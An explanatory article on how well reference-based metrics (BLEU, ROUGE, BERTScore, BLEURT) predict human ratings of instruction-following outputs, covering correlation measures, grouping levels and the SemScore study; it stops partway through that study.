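# How well BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT predict human judgements of instruction-following outputs

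## The four metrics and the human ratings they are meant to predict

BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT are automatic metrics for machine-written text. Each compares an output with a reference, an answer to the same request by a person or a strong model, and returns a number meant to reflect the output's quality. Researchers designed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries, and first tested BERTScore and BLEURT mainly on translation, where two good answers tend to be similar. They now also apply all four to instruction-following outputs, which are language models' answers to requests in ordinary language, such as "write a social media post about X". Two good answers to such a request can share almost no words, so a metric that tracks human ratings of translations may not track human ratings of these outputs.

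### How people rate an answer

The simplest rating is a grade. *SEMSCORE* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared nine metrics on the outputs of twelve models, using four grades: A for a valid and satisfying response, B for an acceptable one with minor errors, C for a relevant one with significant errors in its content, and D for an irrelevant or invalid one. On a Likert scale, raters give points instead, often for one quality at a time. In *HELM Instruct*, by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, crowdworkers gave each response separate scores from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, talk to two models and vote for the better one instead of scoring each one.

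These ratings are not interchangeable. *HELM Instruct* gives the example of a question about smelly gym shoes. One answer suggests, in two sentences, washing the shoes or spraying them with deodoriser, and another sets out seven steps. A rater who wants completeness will pick the long answer and one who wants conciseness will pick the short one, but a vote alone does not record the reason for the choice. Raters also disagree with each other. *HELM Instruct* used two pools of crowdworkers and two language models as raters, and the correlation between any two of these four on individual responses was between 0.48 and 0.72, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

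Human ratings also cost money and time. Two crowdworker ratings of one response cost the *HELM Instruct* team $0.76 plus platform charges. At that price, rating twelve models on 252 instructions, the size of Aynetdinov and Akbik's comparison, would cost about $2,300, and a team that changes its model must pay again for the new version. Lin, in *ROUGE*, put the human work for a large evaluation of summaries in 2003 at over 3,000 hours, even with only a few simple questions about language quality and content. A metric costs almost nothing to run and gives the same text the same score every time if the settings don't change.

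### How often researchers still report the metrics

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They analysed the 3,334 papers on the thirty most common text-generation tasks. Human readers checked a sample, and the extraction matched them more than 90% of the time on papers about text generation.

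About 95% of the 3,334 papers reported some automatic metric, and that share hardly changed. The use of LLM judges, large language models prompted to rate outputs, rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Even in translation, where BLEU is still the most common metric, its use fell from 88.6% of papers in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025. In the team's tally of metric names, BLEU has a count of 2,384, ROUGE 1,838 and BERTScore 886. BLEURT is not in the top ten, where the lowest count is 247.

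Yang and colleagues left instruction following out of their main analysis, arguing that it measures compliance with constraints and not the quality of text. That is debatable when the instruction is to write a persuasive post. A separate count covers 131 papers on instruction following, of which 41% reported accuracy, 28% reported a win rate (how often a model's answer beats a rival's) and 16%, or about 21 papers, reported ROUGE. Reference-based metrics are therefore still used in this area, but only in a minority of papers.

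Authors seldom state what quality such a metric is supposed to measure. Two annotators checked 50 of the papers and found a stated quality for 12% of the uses of BLEU, 11% of those of ROUGE and none of those of BERTScore. In practice the scores serve as a general proxy for "good", and only a comparison with human ratings can show whether that use is justified.

### BLEU

A short example from Aynetdinov and Akbik's data illustrates the arithmetic. The instruction asks for examples of what people say when someone arrives safely. The reference is "Glad you made it safe and sound." A model responded "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues," which received a human rating of A.

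BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it computes a precision, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the count, so that an n-gram can match only as often as it occurs in the reference: a response that repeated "safe" seven times would earn one match. If there are several references, the limit for each n-gram is its highest count in any one of them. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty, BP:

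BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

Here pₙ is the clipped precision for runs of n words, and each weight wₙ is normally ¼. The penalty is 1 if the response is longer than the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the response and r is the reference length closest to c. The penalty lowers the scores of short responses because even two or three well-chosen words could reach full precision. A response half as long as the reference keeps about 37% of its score.

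The geometric mean is a problem for short texts because a single precision of zero makes the whole product zero. This rarely happens in translation research, where BLEU adds up the counts over an entire test set before dividing, but it happens often when scoring a single answer. Implementations therefore use smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small positive number. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) introduced SacreBLEU, a program meant to make scores comparable. By default, it uses exponential smoothing, which gives the first precision without a match half a match, the next a quarter and the next an eighth. SacreBLEU also treats the full stop as a token, so both sentences in the example have eight tokens and the brevity penalty is 1.

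| Length of n-gram | Matches | N-grams in the response | Precision after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ("you" and the full stop) | 8 | 2 / 8 = 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 0.5 / 7 = 7.14% |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.25 / 6 = 4.17% |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.125 / 5 = 2.5% |

Aynetdinov and Akbik report a score of 6.57 out of 100, which is the geometric mean of the last column.

Very little of that number comes from the response. Three of its four factors are substitutes for zero, and a different substitute gives a different score. SacreBLEU has other smoothing options, and on the same pair of sentences a tenth of a match for every zero yields 3.3, while adding one to the matches and to the totals for all runs longer than a single word yields 16.5. With no smoothing the score is 0. (Deleting the two full stops, oddly enough, changes nothing: the lost match and the smaller totals cancel exactly.)

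The choice of settings matters less on whole translation test sets, but Post still found differences of up to 1.8 points between common configurations, mainly because research groups split and normalised the reference text in different ways. Sacrebleu therefore prints its settings beside every score, including the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the tokeniser and the smoothing, and a BLEU score for a single chatbot answer means little without them.

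### ROUGE

ROUGE-N also counts shared n-grams but divides by the number in the reference, where BLEU divides by the number in the response:

ROUGE-N = n-grams of the reference that also occur in the output ÷ all n-grams of the reference

It therefore measures recall, or how much of the reference the output covers. This suits summaries, where omissions are a serious fault. If there are several references, Lin's program scores the output against each and takes the highest score.

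ROUGE-L drops the fixed n. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. For a reference of m words and an output of n words:

R = LCS / m,  P = LCS / n,  F = (1 + β²) R P / (R + β² P)

The parameter β sets the weight of recall R against precision P. In the summarisation contests for which Lin built the metric, β was so large that only recall counted. The Google implementation that Aynetdinov and Akbik used weights the two equally.

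Lin gives an example in which the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one pair of neighbouring words with the reference, even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5, because their longest common subsequences with the reference have three and two words respectively. But it also gives 0.5 to "the gunman police killed", because it counts only one longest subsequence and ignores the other matching pair.

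The response in the safe-arrival exchange received the top grade, but its longest common subsequence with the reference is the single word "you". The Google version of ROUGE-L discards punctuation, which leaves seven words on each side. Recall and precision are both 1/7, so the score is 0.143 for any value of β. If the full stops counted, the score would be 2/8, or 0.25.

### BERTScore and BLEURT

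The two newer metrics, BERTScore and BLEURT, use BERT instead of exact matching. BERT is a language model that converts each token of a text into a vector called a contextual embedding. The embedding depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has a different embedding next to "river" than next to "loan". Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compute these vectors for every token in the reference x and in the output y, and then the cosine similarity of every reference token with every output token. Matching is greedy: each token pairs with whichever token in the other text is most similar, even if another token has already paired with it. The averages of these best similarities are a recall and a precision:

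R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

F = 2 P R / (P + R)

All vectors have length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine. An optional step weights each word by −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so rare words have more influence.

BERTScore recognises paraphrases better than BLEU does. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence repeats two words in a row and the right one repeats only "cars". BERTScore's embeddings allow "imported" to match "foreign". In the safe-arrival exchange, "arrived" can likewise get partial credit for matching "made it", though how much depends on the underlying model. BERTScore's designers recommended RoBERTa-large for English, while Aynetdinov and Akbik used a version of DeBERTa, and scores from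 the two models are not comparable. A raw score of 0.65 also has no fixed meaning, because BERTScores fall in a narrow range. To spread the scores out without changing their order, the designers offer a rescaling, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs.

In BERTScore a person wrote the rule that turns similarities into a score. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, let the network learn that rule. BLEURT takes the reference and the candidate together as one input to BERT. It then applies a linear layer to the vector v of a special token that represents the pair:

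score = W v + b

BLEURT starts from an ordinary BERT and is trained in two further stages. Human ratings are scarce, so the first stage uses synthetic sentence pairs. The team took 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia and produced about 6.5 million altered versions by blanking out words and having BERT fill the gaps, translating sentences into another language and back, and deleting words at random. For each pair, the network learns to predict signals that can be computed automatically, including the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and a classifier's prediction of whether the original entails or contradicts the altered version. Human ratings are used only in the second stage, which trains the network to minimise the squared difference between its score and the human rating.

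Those human ratings came from an annual translation contest, WMT, and concerned news sentences; a further experiment used short texts generated from structured data. BLEURT did well on the contest's 2017 data. Averaged over seven languages, its correlation with human ratings (Pearson's r) was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the best BERTScore and 0.48 for sentence-level BLEU. That result doesn't cover blog posts or code, and Sellam and colleagues warned that a learned metric may fail when the texts it scores become less like the texts it learned from. They had in mind newer and better translation systems, whose output differs less from those texts than responses to open requests do. Aynetdinov and Akbik mistakenly describe BLEURT as "reference-free", although the reference is half of its input.

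### Sentence embeddings and LLM judges

Two other methods often appear alongside these four. The first, sentence-embedding similarity, compares whole texts instead of matching tokens. A network converts the output into one vector and the reference into another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 to 1. SemScore, Aynetdinov and Akbik's version, uses a small public model called all-mpnet-base-v2, trained on a billion sentence pairs.

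An LLM judge works from a written prompt. In Aynetdinov and Akbik's version, adapted from a method called G-Eval, the prompt contains the instruction, the output and a description of the four grades, and the judge replies with a number from 1 (best) to 4. It receives no reference, although other judges do. AlpacaEval, another LLM-judge method, has GPT-4 compare a model's answer with that of a fixed rival model. LLM judges can be noisy on single answers and still do well on averages. In *HELM Instruct*, scores from an early GPT-4 correlated with those of the two crowdworker pools at 0.66 and 0.56 on individual responses, and at 0.85 and 0.90 after averaging within each of the seven sets of instructions.

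### What the scores miss

A reference is only one of many possible good answers. Aynetdinov and Akbik note that BLEU and ROUGE generally need several references, while instruction datasets usually supply one. Embeddings help when an output expresses the reference's content in other words, as in the safe-arrival exchange, but many good answers have different content. Zhang and colleagues, in *HELM Instruct*, imagine a request for a weekend activity with a reference about sports. They expect a suggestion to have dinner with friends, which is a perfectly good answer, to get a very low score from both BERTScore and ROUGE-L. The same objection applies to sentence embeddings and BLEURT, which also measure closeness to the reference. Even when only one answer is right, it can be written in different ways. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that BLEU did poorly on mathematics,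 and they suspect that differences in how equivalent expressions are written are the cause.

The opposite error also occurs, when a bad answer scores highly because it reuses the reference's words. Suppose a model had responded "Sorry you made it safe and sound." Seven of its eight tokens match the reference, as do six of its seven two-token sequences, five of six three-token sequences and four of five four-token sequences. Its BLEU score would be 84.1 and its ROUGE-L 0.857, compared with 6.57 and 0.143 for the response that earned an A. Embedding metrics reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Aynetdinov and Akbik asked models for the genres of the television series *Manifest*, with the reference "Mystery, Sci-Fi, Drama". One response listed these three but missed the top grade because it added "Thriller". It scored 0.855 on BERTScore and 0.913 on SemScore, while a social media post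 in the same data that was graded A but worded differently from its reference scored 0.654 and 0.722.

Reference-based metrics penalize factual errors that replace a word or number in the reference. Chang and colleagues give the example of a request for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response that people preferred had a BLEU of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the other response, partly because it shared the figure 6.1 with the reference. The effect is small because BLEU gives a wrong number no more weight than a missing "approximately". BLEURT has some training against contradiction through its entailment signal, but that signal came from another classifier, not from people checking facts.

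Finally, none of the four metrics takes the instruction as input. A limit of fifty words or a demand for formal language affects the score only to the extent that the reference reflects it. One instruction in Aynetdinov and Akbik's data asks for words that fit the pattern "H_AR_". The reference lists six, including "heard", "heart" and "hoard". A model answered "HARD, HARSH, HEART". Two of these three words break the pattern, and the response got a C. Its ROUGE-L was still 0.222, higher than that of the A-grade remark about a safe arrival, because one of its three words matched the list of six. The GPT-4 judge gave the response its best score, even though its prompt included the pattern.

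## How a metric is checked against human ratings

Researchers check a metric through meta-evaluation, in which they collect human ratings for many outputs, run the metric on the same outputs and compare the two sets of scores. They need many outputs because every metric misjudges some, and a few striking failures don't show how often it does.

The data fill two tables of the same shape, with N models as rows and M instructions as columns. In the human table Z, the cell zᵢⱼ holds the rating of model i's answer to instruction j. In the metric table X, the cell xᵢⱼ holds the metric's score for the same answer. Aynetdinov and Akbik's study, with twelve models and 252 instructions, has 3,024 cells in each table. An invented example with three models and three instructions shows the layout:

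| Model | Human ratings on instructions 1, 2, 3 | Average | Metric scores on instructions 1, 2, 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.367 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.300 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.233 |

To reduce two tables to one number, a researcher must choose a correlation coefficient and a grouping, which determines which cells go into each correlation. Either choice can change the result, and in this example they can change its sign.

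### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau is a count of pairs. A pair of outputs, or of models, is concordant if the metric and the human ratings put the two in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties:

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

The share of pairs in the right order is then (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.5 means 75% of pairs, and a tau of 0 is no better than tossing a coin. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, had twenty models fill gaps in stories and compared BERTScore with scores for five aspects of quality. Tau was between 0.021 and 0.054, which corresponds to about 51% to 53% of pairs. (The quality scores came from GPT-4.1-mini, not from people.)

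Ratings on a short scale produce many ties, and most studies therefore use a variant called tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + T_z))

Tₓ is the number of pairs that tie only in the metric's scores, and T_z is the number that tie only in the human ratings. The formula excludes pairs that tie in both.

Tau ignores the size of a difference, so it penalises a metric as much for swapping two almost equally good models as for swapping an excellent model and a poor one. Tau-b also gives no credit for correctly scoring two outputs as equal. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) illustrates this with six outputs that have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right if correct ties count. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets only 9 right because it assigns different scores to the four equal outputs.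 Their tau-b values are almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.77. The paper proposes counting correct ties as successes and using tie calibration, which treats nearly equal metric scores as ties.

### Pearson's r

Pearson's r uses the scores themselves and measures how close their relation is to a straight line:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

Here x̄ and z̄ are the averages of the two sets of scores. Stretching or shifting a metric's scale doesn't change r, so neither does BERTScore's optional rescaling when it uses one baseline throughout. A metric that ranks every output in the same order as the human ratings still has an r below 1 if its scores don't rise linearly with those ratings.

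The main weakness of r is its sensitivity to outliers. Suppose five models have average human ratings of 3.4, 3.3, 3.2, 3.1 and 1.0, and a metric gives them 0.31, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 and 0.10. The metric ranks the four good models in reverse order, but r is 0.98 because the bad model is far below the others on both scales. Tau is −0.2, since only the four pairs that involve the bad model, out of ten, are in the right order.

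Weak systems can raise a metric's correlation with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) discusses results from the 2019 WMT translation contest, where leading metrics reached correlations as high as 0.9 over large groups of systems, but some correlations were negative among the four best systems alone. Weak systems can also raise tau, though usually by less. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compares human and automatic rankings of 75 search systems, where tau fell from 0.89 to 0.84 when the bottom fifteen were excluded.

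The two coefficients can also disagree about where a metric works best. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives both for BLEU on the 2017 contest data. For eleven German–English systems r was 0.923 and tau 0.564, which means that BLEU ordered 43 of the 55 pairs as the human ratings did. For sixteen Chinese–English systems r was lower, at 0.864, but tau was 0.767, or 106 of 120 pairs. Someone who looked only at r would conclude that BLEU was more reliable for German, although it misordered 22% of the German–English pairs and 12% of the Chinese–English ones. (The paper's own text puts the surplus of agreements over disagreements for Chinese at 86 percentage points, but that is the value of r. The correct figure is 77.)

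### Four ways to group the scores

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four groupings. In the formulas below, c stands for either coefficient.

| Grouping | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| System level | c(row averages of X, row averages of Z) | Does the metric rank the models as people do overall? |
| Input level | (1/M) Σⱼ c(column j of X, column j of Z) | Given one instruction, does it rank the models' answers as people do? |
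| Item level | (1/N) Σᵢ c(row i of X, row i of Z) | Given one model, does it pick out the instructions that the model answered well? |
| Global level | c(all cells of X, all cells of Z) | Does a higher score mean a better answer, whichever model wrote it and whatever the instruction was? |

A company choosing between two models needs a metric that agrees with human ratings at the system level. A program that generates ten answers and keeps the best one needs agreement at the input level. Agreement at the item level matters to a developer looking for a model's weak spots, and agreement at the global level matters to anyone who wants to discard all answers below a fixed score.

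The names for these levels vary from paper to paper. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag call the input level "group-by-item", and their "group-by-system" is the item level in the table above. Hossain and colleagues call the input level "sample-level", but *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses that term for a single correlation over 4,500 outputs, which is the global level. A reader comparing two published correlations therefore has to check the formula behind each.

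### How averages can hide failure

In the example with models A, B and C, the metric ranks the answers to each of the first two instructions in the reverse of the correct order. It ranks the answers to the third correctly, with much larger gaps between the scores, and those gaps have the most influence on the averages.

| Grouping | Kendall's tau-b | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| System level | 1 | 1 |
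| Input level | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Global level | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| Item level | undefined | undefined |

The input-level value is the average of −1, −1 and 1. In a study that reported only the system-level value, this metric would look perfect, but anyone using it to choose the best answer would get the worst one two times out of three.

The item level is undefined because each model has the same human rating on every instruction, so both formulas divide by zero. This also happens in real data, especially at the input level, where every model may get the top grade on an easy instruction. Researchers usually leave these cases out of the average, so a metric can raise its average by giving tied scores on difficult inputs. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag rounded the scores of a strong translation metric into a few equal-width steps, which made all its scores tie on some difficult sentences. Those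 sentences dropped out, and the metric's average tau-b rose by a large margin.

Real metrics also do much better on averages than on single outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated correlations for most of their metrics on summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of structured data. These are the averages over all their data:

| Metric | System level | Global level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
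| BLEU | 0.52 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore (F) | 0.60 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge, scale of 1 to 5 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The three reference-based metrics were somewhat useful for ranking systems, but on average they were no use for finding a system's better outputs. The judge, at 0.31, was only moderately good at finding them. The table omits BLEURT because its scores lack the fixed range that the estimates required. One likely reason for the gap between the two tasks is that a single output's score depends heavily on how many other good answers were possible, which affects all systems alike. Averaging over many inputs cancels much of that noise.

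*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, cites earlier work with the same pattern, but the pattern doesn't always hold. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) examined texts generated from structured data and found only one statistically significant correlation between a metric and human ratings at the system level. At the sentence level, all the correlations were significant, ranging from 0.49 to 0.73. This is partly because, with only a handful of systems to compare, even a fairly high correlation isn't significant. However, a metric that does well on single outputs can still rank systems badly. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) found that XCOMET, a leading translation metric, scored one system's translations lower than other systems' translations of the same human-rated quality. Averaging over more outputs doesn't remove an error that consistently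 affects the same system.

### Average scores and average ranks

System-level results also depend on how a study combines each model's scores. Suppose two models answer three instructions, and people rate the first model's answers 4, 4 and 1 and the second's 3, 3 and 4, where higher is better. The second model ranks higher by mean rating (3.3 to 3), but the first ranks higher by median (4 to 3).

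| | Ratings | Average rating | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4, 4, 1 | 3.00 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 |
| Second model | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |

The second model has the better average rating, but the first has the better average rank because it wins on two instructions out of three. The average rating reflects how bad the first model's third answer is, while the average rank counts that answer as an ordinary loss. Which measure is preferable depends on how much harm a very bad answer does. Averaging ratings such as A to D is also difficult to justify, because it treats the step from A to B as equal to the step from C to D.

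*What are the best systems?* (2022) argues for combining systems' ranks instead of averaging their scores, and finds that this leads to different conclusions about which systems are best. Its method is to find a consensus ranking, the order closest to all the individual rankings, which is very slow to compute exactly for many systems. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the Borda count, a good approximation that adds up each system's ranks over all outputs. A metric's correlation with human judgement can therefore change when a study switches from average scores to average ranks, even if the ratings stay the same.

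### Which correlation measure is most reliable?

Gao and colleagues compared twelve measures of how well a metric agrees with human ratings, combining the four groupings with three coefficients: Pearson's r, Kendall's tau-b and Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks. They applied these measures to 32 metrics. Fourteen were conventional, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT, and 18 were GPT models with different prompts and settings. The human ratings came from six datasets, which the team split into 30 subsets by source and by the quality being rated. None of the six datasets consists of answers to open instructions.

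The first test is of discriminative power (DP), a measure's ability to tell two metrics apart. For each of the 496 pairs of metrics, the team calculated the difference between their correlations with the human ratings. They then randomly swapped the two metrics' scores on individual outputs and recalculated the difference, repeating this 1,000 times. The share of these random differences that were larger than the real one is a p-value, and a small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation. DP is the average p-value over all pairs, so lower is better.

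The second test, ranking consistency (RC), measures how closely the rankings of all the metrics agree between two random halves of the inputs. RC is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, averaged over 1,000 splits, and higher is better. Each cell below gives DP and then RC, averaged over the 30 subsets.

| Grouping | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global level | 0.107 / 0.774 | 0.118 / 0.770 | 0.125 / 0.753 |
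| Input level | 0.128 / 0.768 | 0.150 / 0.738 | 0.149 / 0.739 |
| Item level | 0.168 / 0.653 | 0.180 / 0.643 | 0.192 / 0.618 |
| System level | 0.136 / 0.698 | 0.339 / 0.485 | 0.381 / 0.486 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that on both tests the system level is the worst grouping and Kendall's tau the worst coefficient. This holds for the row and column averages, but system-level Pearson does better than all three item-level measures on both tests. The system level comes last on average only because of the two rank-based coefficients.

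Most of the trouble comes from datasets with very few systems. Five systems make ten pairs, so without ties tau can take only eleven values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Many of the 32 metrics will then share a value, and one swapped pair can move a metric past several others. In the team's detailed results, system-level tau has an average DP of 0.53 on the fourteen subsets with five systems and 0.25 on the other sixteen. But more systems don't always help. On one subset with sixteen systems and relevance ratings for texts generated from data, the RC of system-level tau was only 0.06, so the metric rankings from the two halves of the data were almost unrelated.

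A third test concerned score granularity, the number of different values a score can take. Three raters using a scale of 1 to 5 can produce 13 different averages, while a GPT judge that answers once can produce only five scores. Gao and colleagues made the GPT scores finer by having the judges rate each output up to ten times and averaging the answers. This raised the correlation with human ratings when it was measured with Pearson's r or Spearman's rho at the input, item or global level. System-level measures and those that use Kendall's tau hardly changed. Gao and colleagues count this stability as a shortcoming, because they had expected the correlation to rise at least until the judge's scores were as fine as the human ones. It can be an advantage for someone comparing a coarse judge with a metric like BERTScore, which almost never produces ties, because the comparison depends less on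 how many times the judge answered.

### Reliable measures can reward the wrong thing

Discriminative power and ranking consistency show whether a measure gives clear and repeatable results, but not whether it gives better metrics higher scores. Global-level Pearson did best on both tests, yet there is strong evidence against it.

In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a deliberately useless metric whose only input is the source sentence, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. On Chinese–English data from the 2023 WMT contest, it ranked fourth at the global level and third at the item level, ahead of BLEURT (tenth and thirteenth) and BERTScore (fourteenth and seventeenth). It ranked last at the input level. Metrics that did not differ significantly shared a rank.

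A source-only metric, which sees the source sentence but not its translation, can still correlate with human ratings because some sentences are harder to translate than others. If it has learned to recognise hard sentences, it can predict lower ratings for all their translations. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) tested a source-only metric on English–German data from 2024. Its global Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.262, compared with 0.201 for BERTScore and 0.149 for BLEU.

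The same thing could happen with instructions. A metric that gave high scores to every answer to a simple greeting and low scores to every answer to a hard puzzle would correlate with human ratings at the global and item levels, even if it ignored what the answers said. DiIanni and Deutsch prove that Pearson's r on a set of scores equals Pearson's r on all the differences between pairs of those scores. With twelve models and 252 instructions, only 16,632 of about 4.57 million pairs of answers (0.36%) respond to the same instruction, so a global correlation mostly reflects differences between answers to different instructions.

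The input level avoids this problem, but each correlation uses only one answer per model. If eleven of twelve answers are perfect and the other has a trivial flaw, the flawed answer is an extreme outlier, and Pearson's r for that instruction depends almost entirely on how the metric scored it. The instruction still counts as much in the average as one whose answers ranged from excellent to useless.

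### Why the system level still matters

The system level did poorly in Gao and colleagues' tests, but it is the only grouping that measures whether a metric ranks systems as human raters do. A developer who has trained a new version of a model usually wants to know whether it is better than the old one, and compares average scores to find out. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) make this argument for summaries in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. They prefer Kendall's tau because the developer's decision depends on which system scores higher. A high p-value in Gao and colleagues' tests often means that a dataset has too few systems to distinguish two metrics, and a different grouping would distinguish them only by measuring something other than how well they rank systems.

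System-level correlations with human ratings can be very uncertain. For ROUGE-2 on a set of sixteen summarisation systems with 100 rated summaries each, the 95% confidence interval for system-level tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could be useless or very good. Deutsch, Dror and Roth reduced some of this uncertainty by averaging each system's metric scores over all 11,490 test documents, while still averaging the human ratings over the 100 rated ones. The intervals became 51% narrower on average for this dataset, but only 16% narrower for another. Much of the remaining uncertainty came from the human ratings, and collecting more of them is expensive.

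The choice of systems also affects the result, because a test that includes both very good and very bad systems contains many easy pairs, which almost any metric can rank correctly. Developers more often compare systems of similar quality. In the papers that Deutsch, Dror and Roth surveyed, new summarisation systems improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on a 100-point scale. For pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than 0.5 points, their best estimate was that ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human judgement.

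## The SemScore study: nine metrics compared on twelve models

Aynetdinov and Akbik tested BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT on answers to open instructions, along with several other automatic methods and their own metric, SemScore. They tested at the system level, comparing each metric's ranking of twelve models with a ranking based on human grades. Another team had written the instructions and graded eight of the models.

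### The instructions and grades from Self-Instruct

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on instructions and answers that GPT-3 itself had generated. Existing tests consisted mostly of research tasks such as classification, so the team wrote a new test of everyday uses. They listed areas where a language model might help, including email, social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote 252 instructions with one reference answer each. Some instructions come with an input, such as a sentence to rewrite, and the answers range from plain text to tables, code and equations.

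Wang and colleagues thought automatic metrics could not evaluate the answers to many of these instructions. They also did not trust ordinary crowdworkers to grade them, because some tasks involve programming or formal logic. Two of the people who had written the instructions therefore graded the answers from A to D.

On this scale, a good answer gets a lower grade if the model keeps writing after it. One instruction was to complete a saying attributed to Einstein that begins "two things are infinite". A model that answered "the universe and human stupidity" got a B. Another model began with the same words but then kept repeating an unrelated line about schooling, and got a C.

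An acceptable answer can also share no words with its reference. A model asked for the web code of a pinkish light red gave #ff66cc, while the reference was #DB7093, and got a B. The same model was asked to turn "David wears a hat everyday" into an alliteration, for which the reference was "David dons a derby daily." It returned the original sentence almost unchanged and got a D. ROUGE-L would give the colour code 0 and the failed alliteration 0.36, because the failed alliteration shares "David" and "a" with its reference.

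The two raters agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 on the four grades and 0.75 when Wang and colleagues only distinguished acceptable answers (A or B) from the rest. The published results use one rater's grades, and the other's showed the same trends.

Both raters saw the reference beside the answers, which came in random order and without the models' names. A reference helps a rater who doesn't know the solution, but it may also lead raters to give higher grades to answers that resemble it. That would favour every metric that measures closeness to the reference, and neither team tested for it.

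### Twelve models, eight of them already graded

Wang and colleagues had graded GPT-3 and seven models built on it. Three are OpenAI's InstructGPT models, text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. The other four are versions of GPT-3 that the team trained on different data: their own Self-Instruct data, a public collection of language tasks called SuperNI, both together, and the public data used to train a model called T0.

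Aynetdinov and Akbik kept these grades and added GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo, LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Their abstract calls all twelve models instruction-tuned, but GPT-3 and LLaMA, which both got very low grades, are base models with no such training.

One person graded most of the new answers, and a second graded a sample of unstated size to check the first. Both were doctoral students in computer science, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.63. The paper does not compare these two raters with Wang and colleagues' raters. If the new raters were stricter or more lenient, the four added models would all move up or down relative to the other eight. This would hardly affect the ranks of GPT-4 or LLaMA, but it could change the rank of Alpaca, which sits between two versions of GPT-3.

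For the eight older models, Aynetdinov and Akbik had only aggregate results, not the grade of each answer. That is enough to calculate a model's average, but not an input-level correlation across all twelve models. The study therefore can't show whether a metric would pick the best of twelve answers to the same instruction. (A breakdown by application, such as Gmail or Leetcode, covers only the four added models.)

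### From grades to correlations

Aynetdinov and Akbik converted the grades A to D into the numbers 1 to 4 and averaged them over the whole dataset for each model. They averaged each metric's scores in the same way, then calculated Kendall's tau and Pearson's r between the two lists of averages. They report absolute values of the correlations because better outputs get lower grade numbers but higher metric scores.

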